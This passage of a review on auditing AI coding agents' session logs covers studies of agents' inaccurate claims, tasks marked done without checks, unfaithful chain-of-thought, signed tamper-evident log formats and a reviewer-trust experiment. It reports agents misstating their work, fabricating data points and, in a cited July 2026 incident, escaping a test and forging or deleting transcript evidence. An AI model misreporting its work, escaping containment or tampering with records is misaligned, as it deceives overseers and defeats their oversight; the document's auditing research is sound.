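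The largest gaps are in the pushback tasks. People found pushback easy to recognise, but the chosen model classified only 79% of prompts correctly. GPT-5.4 reached 83%, but the researchers rejected it because of the cost of giving it the whole conversation for every prompt. If chance agreement is about 50%, as it was in the human check, the chosen model's 79% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.58, well below the 0.89 between people.

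This makes the 46% quite uncertain. If the model mislabels 21% of all prompts, the true rate could be between 25%, if every mistake is a false alarm, and 67%, if every mistake is a missed pushback. The errors probably cancel out to some extent, but the published accuracy alone doesn't show how much. With only 100 labels, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. The published figure is also probably slightly too high, since the researchers used the same labels to choose the instructions and to report the result.

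Model judges can do better on some tasks. Rahman and colleagues compared labels from three language models with 618 human labels of why someone had changed a piece of code, such as fixing a defect or adding a feature. The models' agreement with the human labels (kappa 0.69 to 0.72) was about the same as the agreement between two people, while keyword rules reached only 0.38.

Baumann and colleagues recommend their labels mainly for finding interesting sessions, and advise researchers to validate them further before relying on them. That caution seems right for the pushback rate, which is probably high but not precisely known.

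### Developers who chose to be logged

Everyone in SWE-chat installed Entire, worked on a public project and allowed the logs to become public, so the dataset contains no private company code. These developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, where people are presumably unusually interested in session logs. Developers in the dataset may also prompt more carefully because others can read the transcripts.

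Failures are also underrepresented. If a user gives up and commits nothing, the log usually doesn't reach the dataset, so the researchers expect their figures for success and efficiency to be too high.

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, avoided this selection by downloading the logs of GitHub's cloud agent directly. In July 2026 they scanned 1.8 million public repositories with more than 10 stars (GitHub users star projects they like) and found agent tasks in 1.98% of them.

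| | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|
| How a session enters the dataset | The developer installs Entire and uploads the log | The researchers download the log from GitHub |
| Sessions | Almost 18,000 | 549,239 |
| Repositories | 707 | 35,810 |
| Agents | Claude Code and several others | GitHub's cloud agent |
| Sessions that produced no commit | Mostly missing | Included |
| Committed code | Included, with the author of each line | Not collected |

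AgentLogs has its own bias, because it covers only people who use this one agent on reasonably popular public projects. They also work with it differently, assigning it a task that it works on alone in a temporary environment. People usually review the result afterwards, so much of the oversight takes place in comments on the pull request.

In one published log, a reviewer told the agent that a list of changes should contain a single entry. The log contains the comment, the agent's reasoning, the three entries the agent deleted and the one it added in their place. This is good evidence that a person read the list and had it corrected, but the log can't show whether the reviewer also read the code.

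AgentLogs can't yet provide a survival rate because Richards and colleagues collected identifiers for pull requests and branches but not the code itself. Other researchers could use the identifiers to retrieve the code that is still available and calculate the rate with and without the failed sessions. Comparing the two rates would give some idea of how much the absence of failed sessions affected SWE-chat's rate of 59.4%.

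## A program written entirely by AI, and the errors in what the AI said about it

As they work, coding agents report that the tests pass, explain why something broke and suggest what to change next. A developer who doesn't read the code has to rely on these statements. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked thousands of these statements for Extractor, a program that Claude wrote in full.

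Extractor analyses Apple's compiled system software to work out the format of the messages that software stores and exchanges. Extractor has 21,000 lines of production code and about as many lines of tests, none of them written by a person. The user gave Claude 678 instructions over 25 sessions, producing 210 commits.

SWE-chat covers hundreds of projects but has a median of only eight sessions per project. The Extractor dataset includes the full commit history, the session transcripts, and Claude's to-do list and notes, but some transcripts are missing because the tool deletes them after 30 days by default and nobody noticed in time.

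### What the user asked for

Nearly half of the instructions (46%) combined two or more requests. One message told Claude to commit the changes when the tests passed, update the to-do list, advise on whether to split a 1,502-line file, and look for other large files. Leith therefore had a language model split these compound instructions before classifying them. In a sample of 50, splitting raised the agreement between two models from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.79.

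The categories came from an earlier study of developers who chatted with an AI inside a code editor. Leith added four, including one for corrections to Claude's conduct rather than its code. Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then classified the requests independently, and a researcher clarified the definitions where the two models often disagreed. On 512 instructions not used in this process, the models agreed with a kappa of 0.808. One researcher also labelled 55 requests and agreed with Claude at 0.71 and with GPT at 0.72. This agreement is good, but the sample is small.

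About 26% of the requests were questions about the project, compared with 8% in the earlier study. Under 2% were reports of a failure, compared with 24%. The user evidently supervised the work mostly by asking Claude about the program and telling it to run checks, so a wrong answer from Claude could easily mislead them.

### Tracing code back to its cause

To trace where the code came from, Leith built a tool that splits each function into blocks wherever the code branches, then looks up each block's history in Git. Git detects moves by comparing whole files, so it can miss a move when someone puts part of a large file into a new one. In that case, the tool searches the old file for the block's text or, if the text isn't unique, for the name of the function around it. It accepts a match only if the commit that seems to have moved the block changed both files. Adding the search by function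 name cut the share of untraceable blocks from 11.4% to 0.4%.

This identifies a commit but not the reason for it. To find the reason, Leith located the command in the session log that had made the commit, and the two models read the instructions and actions leading up to it. Both attributed about 90% of the 1,848 blocks to planned work or a review of existing code, and the rest to a bug, a failed test or some other problem. They agreed less on the details. GPT traced 437 blocks to reviews of existing code, while Claude traced 673.

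### Errors that never reached a commit

A commit history leaves out mistakes that the agent fixes before saving its work. Leith recovered some of these from the logs by searching for runs of pytest, a program that tests Python code. The search picked out cases where a test failed, Claude edited something, and an overlapping test then passed.

The same pattern occurs when Claude breaks the code on purpose to see whether a test will fail. A model therefore classified each case as a real error or not, and a person checked every case classified as real and corrected two mistakes.

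Of 105 code-generation events, 15 (14.3%) contained a real error that Claude fixed before committing. In eight of these, the new test was wrong, and in three, Claude had changed the code correctly but hadn't updated a test or script that depended on it. The other four (3.8% of all events) were errors in the program's own logic.

The true rate could be higher, because the method finds only errors that a test caught, and Claude wrote the tests. If Claude misunderstood Apple's format, it could write the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test would pass. The 90 events without an error also include repeat runs that only confirmed earlier results, which lowers the percentage. Because there are so few events, the margin of error is wide, at roughly 9% to 22%.

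### Checking the AI's claims

To check the claims Claude made to the user, Leith had GPT-5.6 Sol split all 678 responses into 9,967 statements. The analysis covered the 6,818 that appeared in closing paragraphs, bold text or summary tables, where a busy reader would probably look first. The models sorted these into facts, explanations of how existing code works, diagnoses of a problem and proposed fixes. They excluded opinions and statements of intent, which can't be checked.

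The method for checking a statement depended on its type. For a fact or an explanation, a script and a model ran, searched or read the version of the code that Claude had been describing. For a diagnosis, they checked whether a fix based on it later solved the problem. For a proposed fix, they checked whether the user had adopted it and whether it had lasted. The model kept collecting evidence until it found nothing new, and then Claude and GPT each gave a verdict.

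The table covers about 3,900 statements. It leaves out those for which the evidence was no longer reproducible.

| What Claude was doing | Accurate, judged by Claude | 95% interval | Accurate, judged by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting or verifying a fact | 94.3% | 93.3–95.2% | 94.4% |
| Explaining a mechanism | 91.1% | 88.0–93.5% | 89.5% |
| Diagnosing a cause | 89.3% | 85.3–92.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposing a fix | 79.4% | 76.2–82.2% | 79.8% |

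A person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement. The difference between explanations and diagnoses is probably noise, since the two models rank them in opposite orders.

The low figure for proposed fixes is misleading. The paper counts 107 proposals as inaccurate because the user didn't adopt them, but a user can turn down a sound idea because it is risky or not worth the effort. Leith acknowledges that these aren't really errors. Without these proposals, accuracy rises to 93.4%, about the same as for facts, so the paper's conclusion that Claude is less reliable when it proposes a fix is poorly supported.

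Some of the false claims contradicted evidence in the same log. When the user couldn't find a file, Claude said it was in a separate environment that the user's commands couldn't reach. Twelve lines later, Claude ran the same command from that environment and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every earlier attempt to create it had failed without a warning. In another response, Claude wrote that the program called certain functions "millions of times", 33 seconds after its own count had shown at most 296,681 calls to any one function.

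### Why one response in four or five contains an error

An accuracy of over 90% sounds high, but a response usually makes several claims. If it makes three, each with an independent 92% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is:

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.78

That leaves a 22% chance of at least one error. Leith found an error in 23.0% of responses based on Claude's verdicts and 21.6% based on GPT's, not counting proposed fixes. Including proposed fixes raises both figures to 29.5%, but some of the extra "errors" are again ideas that the user declined.

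Errors are not independent. Around 8% of responses contain two or more, whereas only about 2% would if each response made three independent claims. Some responses make far more than three claims, and a single misunderstanding can produce several false ones. The analysis covers only a little over half of the 6,818 statements, so checking the rest might well reveal errors in more responses.

These rates come from one project with an unusual task. Claude may make fewer mistakes about an ordinary website, or more when a less careful user is in charge.

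### Tasks marked complete without a check

Agents frequently claim that a task is finished. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) measured how often a check supported that claim. They analysed 45 sessions that Khan, an engineer at Intel, ran with GitHub Copilot's agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of these episodes.

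Their software counted an episode as verified if the agent ran some check after its last edit. Formal tests made up 4.5% of these checks. More often, the agent ran the changed program or opened the page in a browser. The first version of the software missed many informal checks and put the unverified share at 42.1%, while the fourth put it at 25.1%.

Khan then read a random sample of 30 episodes with each label. Of those labelled unverified, 25 (83.3%) really were, and so was one of the 30 labelled verified (3.3%). Applying these rates to all the episodes gives the corrected estimate:

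0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

So about 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without independent verification, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

The figure for individual tasks is worse. The agent kept a to-do list, and 186 of the 322 tasks it marked complete after editing (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the "completed" mark. Part of the difference comes from the timing rule. An agent that ticks off five tasks and then tests everything once would have five unproven completions, even if the test covered all of them. If the user replies "now run the tests", the check falls into the next episode and doesn't count towards the one with the edit. The logs also leave out any testing Khan did by hand.

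The share of episodes without a successful check could also be higher than 23.4%, because the software detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed. An agent that ran a test and stopped after it failed would count as having verified its work. All of this comes from one developer using one product, and that developer did the auditing, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

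Khan and Kumar K S also found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that records only requests would show these edits as made.

### When an AI summarises the log

Few reviewers will read a full session log, and there can be good reasons to withhold it. In Khan's log, for example, 16 of the 45 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. The obvious shortcut is to have an AI summarize the log.

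*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, used coding agents to add two test cases to a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion, moves through materials. Their rules required each commit to state how much AI had contributed and to come with a human-readable log of the AI interactions. They also kept the raw session files.

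They report that the AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They don't give an example or count how often it happened, so it is hard to tell how serious the omissions were. For the council's late fees, a summary that read "Added late-fee calculation with a maximum charge" would be accurate but would leave out that the agent had chosen the £10 limit without asking Asha.

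The agents' accounts would have been little help in finding two other errors in the project. In one test case, the agent left a term out of an equation because the published paper it was working from was ambiguous, and people found the omission through review and testing. In the other, the team asked the agent to read data points off a graph, and it made some of them up without expressing doubt. An AI summarising that session from the agent's messages alone would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

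Bhave and colleagues suggest telling the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts in its summaries. But they found that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so they recommend a Git hook that automatically attaches the raw log to each contribution. To save space, they would keep full logs for recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Lossless compression would preserve all the information, but replacing an old log with a summary could remove the only record of a decision after people have forgotten it.

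### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

A raw log may also contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its decision. Researchers call it faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models go on deliberating in writing after they have settled on an answer. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. A second model read the reasoning up to the same point and judged which answer, if any, the first had reached. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the text does not show how settled the answer is.

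The team scored this by comparing how quickly the two predictions improved as the reasoning went on. A score near 0 means they improved together. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on questions that mostly test recall but only 0.012 on hard science questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its gap shrank on hard questions but didn't disappear. On the easier set, the team could stop the reasoning early and cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy.

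Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the likely answer.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reader can tell which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. They took mathematical solutions by small models, restarted the model 50 times from each point in the reasoning, and counted how often it reached the original answer. They considered a step important if it changed the probability of reaching that answer by a clear margin. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

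Model judges that read only the text were poor at finding such steps. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the highest score that the noisy measurements allowed. Training helped a good deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. The measure counts a step as unimportant if the model would almost always have taken it, even if the answer logically depends on it, so a step's low score doesn't prove that it was unnecessary.

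The best case for reading the reasoning anyway comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). In a common test, researchers put a clue to the answer in a question and check whether the model mentions using it. Models often don't, but the usual clues are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, therefore added harder clues, such as one that gives the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002.

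METR examined 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. In only three did the model plausibly neither show the main steps nor mention the clue. Another model, given the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a clue was used. It did almost as well when the clue was simple and the first model didn't acknowledge using it in its reasoning.

This is strong evidence that complicated reasoning is hard to hide, at least for the 2025 models in the test. The evidence depends on a generous standard, since a model could pass by working through the clue while falsely attributing the numbers to a dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the results were unreliable even for hard clues. The unnatural prompt used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them more open about doing so.

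The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. If 10 sessions in 1,000 involved something improper, it would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 38 others. Flags are useful for choosing which logs to read, but a flag alone would be weak evidence against anyone.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the clue test, arguing that reasoning that omits a clue may be incomplete rather than false. In their experiments with small models, the test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. Yet in many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had some effect on the answers.

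They also had the models answer each question many times. When the clue was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For clues hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference. The objection is fair about what to call the omission, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because a log contains only the attempt that produced the work.

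Even finding what a model decided can be difficult. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions AI agents stated in their reasoning with what they then did in simulations. The mismatch rate differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers searched the text for typical phrases or had the agents tag their decisions.

Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning, which is recorded in Asha's log, that libraries usually cap late fees. Together with her prompt, which doesn't mention a maximum, this is good evidence that the agent introduced the £10 limit, but weaker evidence of why it did. The agent might have taken the figure from an old comment in the same file without mentioning the comment. An auditor who suspected this could run the prompt with the same model 20 times with the comment deleted and 20 times with it in place. If the £10 limit appeared only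 when the comment was there, the comment was probably the source, even though the agent gave a different explanation.

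## Signed records that tie agent sessions to a finished change

An auditor who reads Asha's log has to trust that it is the log her coding tool wrote. A transcript is usually a text file, so Asha could open it and add a £10 maximum to her first prompt. She could also cut the turn in which the agent mentions the limit, or hand over two conversations and withhold a third. The auditor couldn't detect any of this from a pasted transcript.

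In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common signed format for such logs. Their first goal is to assure readers that the record matches the conversation that took place. They note that most agents save conversations as text that anyone can change in an ordinary editor. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and this version expired on 29 August 2026.

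Agents can tamper with records too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. The investigators also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts.

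### How a changed log fails its check

A digest is a hash, like the short codes Agent Trace computes from lines of code. With a good method such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character digests, nobody can in practice find a second file with the same digest.

In a chained log, the digest of each entry depends on the entry's text and on the digest before it. Real digests take a computer to calculate, but a toy version shows the idea:

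digest = last two digits of (3 × previous digest + number of characters in the entry)

The first entry uses 0 as the previous digest. Suppose Asha's log has three entries, and she later adds ", maximum £10" to the first.

| Entry | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 20p a day for late books | 31 | 44 |
| Wrote 16 lines in fees.py | 18 | 57 |
| Asha committed the file | 77 | 94 |

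If Asha changes only the text, the check fails at the first entry, because 44 doesn't match the stored 31. If she replaces the 31 with 44 as well, the check fails at the second entry. But she could recompute the whole chain, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, and then every entry would pass. Someone else can catch her only if they have a copy of the original final digest, 77. The same copy would reveal a missing last entry, which the check alone would miss because the first two entries still pass.

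A digital signature makes forgery harder. The signer's software combines the file's digest with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. Asha can't sign an altered log without the secret key, but if the key is on her own laptop, the signature offers little protection against her.

Brömme suggests depositing digests outside the organisation, such as on a blockchain or with a timestamping service, while the sensitive text stays inside. The deposit proves that the file existed by a certain time, but not that it is a true record, because an attacker who controls the logging software could replace the real conversation with a harmless one before the deposit. Outsiders still have to trust an operator that keeps the log on its own systems, even if the software only allows additions.

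A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the record. Two programs may write the same event with the fields in a different order and get different digests, so Brömme recommends setting a standard layout before computing them. His paper describes a design but doesn't test it.

### One commit and three sessions

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, apply these techniques to software development. Both work for JFrog, which sells Artifactory, a registry where companies store their software packages. They describe the parts of a system but don't report using it, and their example records only illustrate the format.

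In the main example, a developer called Ada uses the code editor Cursor and a Claude model to limit how often other programs can call an ordering service. Three sessions lead to one commit, bf02510.

A collector first captures each session by receiving events from the coding tool's hooks, reading the tool's transcript, or recording the traffic between the tool and the model. Kainan and Hershman insist that no tool the agent can call should be able to reach the log store or the signing key. By their account, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found forged tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is good reason for the restriction. The agents in that incident passed messages through an internal installation of Artifactory, the product that holds the logs in the paper's examples. A company that adopted the design would therefore need to keep its evidence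 in a registry that its agents can't write to.

The collector produces one log per session. Ada's first log has nine events, including her prompt, the agent's reasoning, its request to read the development guidelines, its creation of a new file, and its reply. Every log must identify the coding tool and its version, but naming the model is optional.

Once the commit exists, the collector creates a statement that identifies it, gives the location and SHA-256 digest of each of the three logs, and lists the tools, guidelines, task, owner and reviewers. The collector then signs the whole statement. If anyone changes a log, it no longer matches its digest in the statement, and changing the digest to match makes the signature invalid.

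A registry stores the logs and the statement. An auditor can trace a commit to its sessions, or find every session that used a suspect tool and the commits linked to those sessions. The second search would be valuable after a company discovers that a tool is malicious. A similar search for a faulty model would miss any log that omits the model's name.

Before the code goes into use, a separate gate checks that an authorised signer signed the statement, that it refers to the right commit and that every log matches its digest. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the release. Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub counts a required check as passed if it is skipped. The evidence check therefore has to fail explicitly.

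The gate can also use a model judge to decide whether the agent followed written policies, and the judge signs its own verdict. The signature protects the verdict from later changes but doesn't make it more accurate, and the paper gives no figures for the accuracy of these verdicts.

Developers often rewrite Git commits before merging them, which can leave a statement referring to a commit that no longer exists. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend creating the statement only when the commit reaches the project's main branch.

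### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the digests match, the three logs are also the ones the signer had at the time. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature doesn't show that the statement is complete or true, and doesn't prevent deletion.

It also protects nothing that happened before the signing. The times in their examples show how much room this can leave.

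| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:51:02 | Ada sends her first prompt |
| 08:52:05 | The first session ends |
| 09:10:00 | A review agent starts reviewing the commit |
| 09:10:44 | The commit comes into existence |
| 09:11:02 | The collector creates the statement |

The log of the first session contains the commit's identifier, which didn't exist until more than 18 minutes after the session ended, so the collector must have completed the log after that. Someone with the same access could have changed Ada's prompt in the meantime, and the collector would have signed the changed version. Depositing a digest as soon as each session ends would remove most of this opportunity.

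The review agent comes from a second example about the same commit, and it starts work 44 seconds before the commit exists. In the first log, the digest recorded after the agent writes the new file is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file (beginning e3b0c442), although the agent reports that it has added the code and the review counts 42 new lines. These are surely slips or placeholders in made-up examples. But real records with the same contradictions would pass every signature and digest check, and only someone who compared the values would notice them.

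Missing sessions are harder to spot. If Ada had also pasted in code from a chatbot in her browser, which the collector doesn't record, the statement would still list three sessions and its signature would still be valid.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through a similar case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log passes its check and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. Zhao and colleagues treat the fourth email as undecided until another record shows who sent it, rather than concluding that the agent hid it, because the log may have lost an entry or a person may have used the same account.

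Zhao and colleagues also prove that a better signature can't solve this problem. In one possible version of the month, the agent sends three approved emails and logs them all. In another, it also sends a fourth, unapproved email that it doesn't log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict. If the verdict is "every email had approval", it is wrong in the second version. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are identical too.

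A reviewer can use an independent record, such as the gateway's, to tell the two versions apart. The proof holds only if this record is accurate and neither the agent nor its operators can alter it. Disproving the firm's claim takes less evidence than supporting it, because a single unapproved email is enough if the list of approvals is complete.

The email case is invented, and Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their method. They do cite a preprint by Dai and colleagues that gives some experimental support for the need for an outside record. Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into records of agents' work. A chained log that the agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

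The company could compare the three sessions for Ada's commit with the model provider's usage records for her work account. This would reveal a fourth session on that account, but not one on a personal account.

If someone deletes one of the three logs, the signed statement still shows that the log existed and where it was, but nobody can read what Ada asked for. Kainan and Hershman consider this useful when a company has to remove personal data. If someone deletes the statement as well, the gate will detect this only if the code has not yet passed through it.

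### The same person as owner and reviewer

The statement about commit bf02510 lists ada@myorg.com as both the owner, who is accountable for it, and the only reviewer. The addresses match because the rules for this type of development require a reviewer and define that person as "the same developer".

So the record contains a reviewer's name but no evidence that the reviewer was independent or that a review took place. It has no field for what Ada looked at, how long she spent on it or what she changed. In the first log, her only action is the opening prompt. She may still have read the code carefully before the commit, and her corrections might be in the other two logs, which the paper doesn't print.

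The paper's example of an agent working alone has the same owner and the same commit, but no reviewer. A company policy that requires a reviewer would block the commit in this example and allow it in the first, where the only difference in the reviewer field is that it contains Ada's address. A stricter policy, requiring the reviewer and the owner to be different people, would be easy for software to enforce and would have blocked the commit in both examples. Ada would then need a colleague as the reviewer, but the colleague could still add their name without reading anything.

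The case of the firm's emails suggests a more useful kind of approval record. One of the emails has a confirmation from the agent's chat window, logged under a user's account. Zhao and colleagues don't accept this as authorisation because the agent's own interface wrote it. The firm's policy requires a separate server to record the approval, the recipient and the digest of the attachment before the email goes out.

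The equivalent for Ada would be an approval that the code-hosting service records with the identifier of the commit she approved. If an agent changed the code afterwards, the approval would no longer apply. An auditor would know who approved which version and when, but not whether that person had understood the code.

### Approvals and waivers in a chained log

JFrog's statement covers how one commit was made. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers the whole life of an AI system, from the choice of model through training and release to later incidents.

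In one invented case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it. In many organisations this information is scattered across software records, configuration files and emails.

Their log records technical events and human decisions in one sequence. A manager can enter an approval, a waiver of a normal requirement or an attestation, such as a statement that testing is complete. For each decision, the log stores who made it, why, what it covers and what conditions apply, which is much more informative than JFrog's reviewer field. If the bank's log shows that a manager approved the chatbot only for a small pilot, investigators can check whether the customer was in that pilot.

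Ojewale and colleagues also built a small working version. Its log is a chain of SHA-256 digests, and the first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous digest. A checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

In the version they built, an auditor can't rely on this check to confirm that nobody has altered or cut the log, although they write that one can. As with Asha's three-entry log, anyone who can write to the file can recompute the chain or remove the latest entries. Their full design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, which would make both much harder to hide.

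They are more cautious about causes. The log can show that an approval came before a release, but not that the approval led to the release or that anyone read it first.

### Records of rules, completion and later changes

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, is concerned with work that turns out right but lacks proper grounds. He divides the necessary records into three types:

- Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts that actually governed a decision, as opposed to documents that the agent merely found.
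- Execution provenance connects each task to evidence of completion that someone can check independently. The agent's own claim that it has finished is not enough.
- Change provenance shows which earlier work depends on a rule or fact that has since changed.

For the council's late fees, these would be the charging policy that allows a maximum of £10, a test showing that the charge stops at £10, and a list of the code to revisit if the council lowers the maximum to £5. JFrog's statement can list a policy that the agent received, but it can't show whether the policy governed a particular decision.

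Salas built a system called MATRIX that keeps these records and compared it with simpler workflows on invented office tasks. MATRIX and the simpler workflows all used Phi-4, a small language model.

| Result | Simpler workflow | MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expected action | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Also cited only rules that applied | 9 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Closed the work despite invalid evidence | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
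| Tasks repeated after a rule changed | 18 | 3 |

In the first comparison, the chosen actions showed no difference, but in six runs the simpler workflow supported a correct action with a source that had no authority over it, such as a research note. In the last row, both systems eventually followed the new rule, but MATRIX identified which tasks depended on the rule and repeated only those.

The numbers are less impressive than they look because the 15 runs are five scenarios repeated three times, and the six faulty citations come from the same two scenarios each time. The simpler workflow also had no separate step for checking citations, which might have caught the errors. A second version of MATRIX, which checked the rules in every case, made citation errors in two runs.

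Salas also reports a serious failure in a test of a MATRIX rule meant to block a decision when a required type of document is missing. The test used 30 sets of documents that AI systems had prepared and judged without seeing the rule. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but it also blocked all seven complete ones, so its 77% score was no better than that of a rule that blocks everything.

JFrog's gate could fail in the same way, because software that applies a rule consistently and signs the result will still block good work if the rule is badly written.

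### Nine errors despite the raw logs

The philosopher Michele Loi keeps detailed records of how AI systems help him write. In an appendix to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), he distinguishes his approval of a text, an entry he has accepted in the project's journal, a saved conversation and a receipt from a remote notary. He stresses that none of these establishes any of the others. His approval of a paragraph during a chat, for instance, doesn't show that any program saved the chat.

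He is equally cautious about his own archive. He withholds one conversation because it contains personal remarks, and he says the records from October 2026 don't prove that the project captured every session.

The paper also contains a good example of a false account based on logs that anyone could check. It draws on 26 test runs in which AI models rated political arguments. An AI assistant's first summary of the runs included invented identifiers, so Loi had a stronger model redo it. The checks compared the new version with the project's lab book, which was itself a summary and contained errors.

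In October 2026, two AI systems separately extracted the data from the raw logs, and Loi published nine corrections. The earlier paper had named the wrong Claude model and stated that the model started afresh before each rating. In fact, in 24 of the 26 runs, all seven ratings came from one continuous conversation. The ratings were therefore not independent, and Loi withdrew his tables of effect sizes and several conclusions.

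Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the raw logs, so a digest check would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to compare the paper with the contents of the logs to find the errors. Loi has now recorded SHA-256 digests for all 26 files, which will let readers confirm that they have the same ones.

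## An experiment on how a work record changes the reviewer's verdict

A genuine and complete record may help a reviewer find a mistake, but it may also just make them more trusting or more suspicious. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to keep the work the same and change only the record. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy*, with language models as the reviewers.

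### One recommendation, four accounts

Each of the 19 items is a request for a restaurant that meets several criteria. In one, the user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and a modest price. The reviewer sees four candidates with their price levels, seven excerpts from Yelp reviews, and an assistant's recommendation. In the sound version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which meets all the criteria. In the flawed version, it recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive. In one excerpt, a customer complains about an $80 meal for two. Every flawed recommendation fails exactly one criterion, and the excerpts always include the evidence against it.

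The recommendation comes with one of four accounts of how the assistant reached it:

| Account | Contents | Example for Chateau West |
|---|---|---|
| None | The recommendation alone | No account |
| Concise | Four steps | The assistant read the criteria and selected Chateau West as the best overall match |
| Detailed | Seven steps, with a check of each criterion | The assistant reviewed the evidence on price and found that Chateau West fits the budget |
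| False verification | The detailed account plus one more step | The assistant looked at the price evidence again and confirmed that Chateau West fits the budget |

The extra step in the last account is false only when the recommendation is flawed. All the accounts come from templates, so they resemble an agent's final report on its own work more than a session log.

Chen and colleagues also varied the labels on the excerpts. Half the time, each label named the restaurant. Otherwise it gave only the topic and whether the comment was favourable, so a reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant had the $80 meal.

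The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B. Their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to check its claims against the evidence before accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Each model judged every combination three times:

5 models × 19 items × 2 versions × 4 accounts × 2 labelling conditions × 3 runs = 4,560 judgments

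Nine replies were unreadable, which left 4,551 for the analysis.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separately measures how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work and how readily they object. It uses H, the share of flawed work that the reviewer flags, and F, the share of sound work that they flag.

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

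criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with higher sensitivity is better at telling the two kinds of work apart. A reviewer with a negative criterion objects readily, and one with a positive criterion is reluctant to object.

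Suppose a manager reviews 100 flawed reports and 100 sound ones, then reviews 200 similar reports with a log attached to each.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without logs | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| With logs | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.84 | −0.95 | 1.80 | 0.06 |

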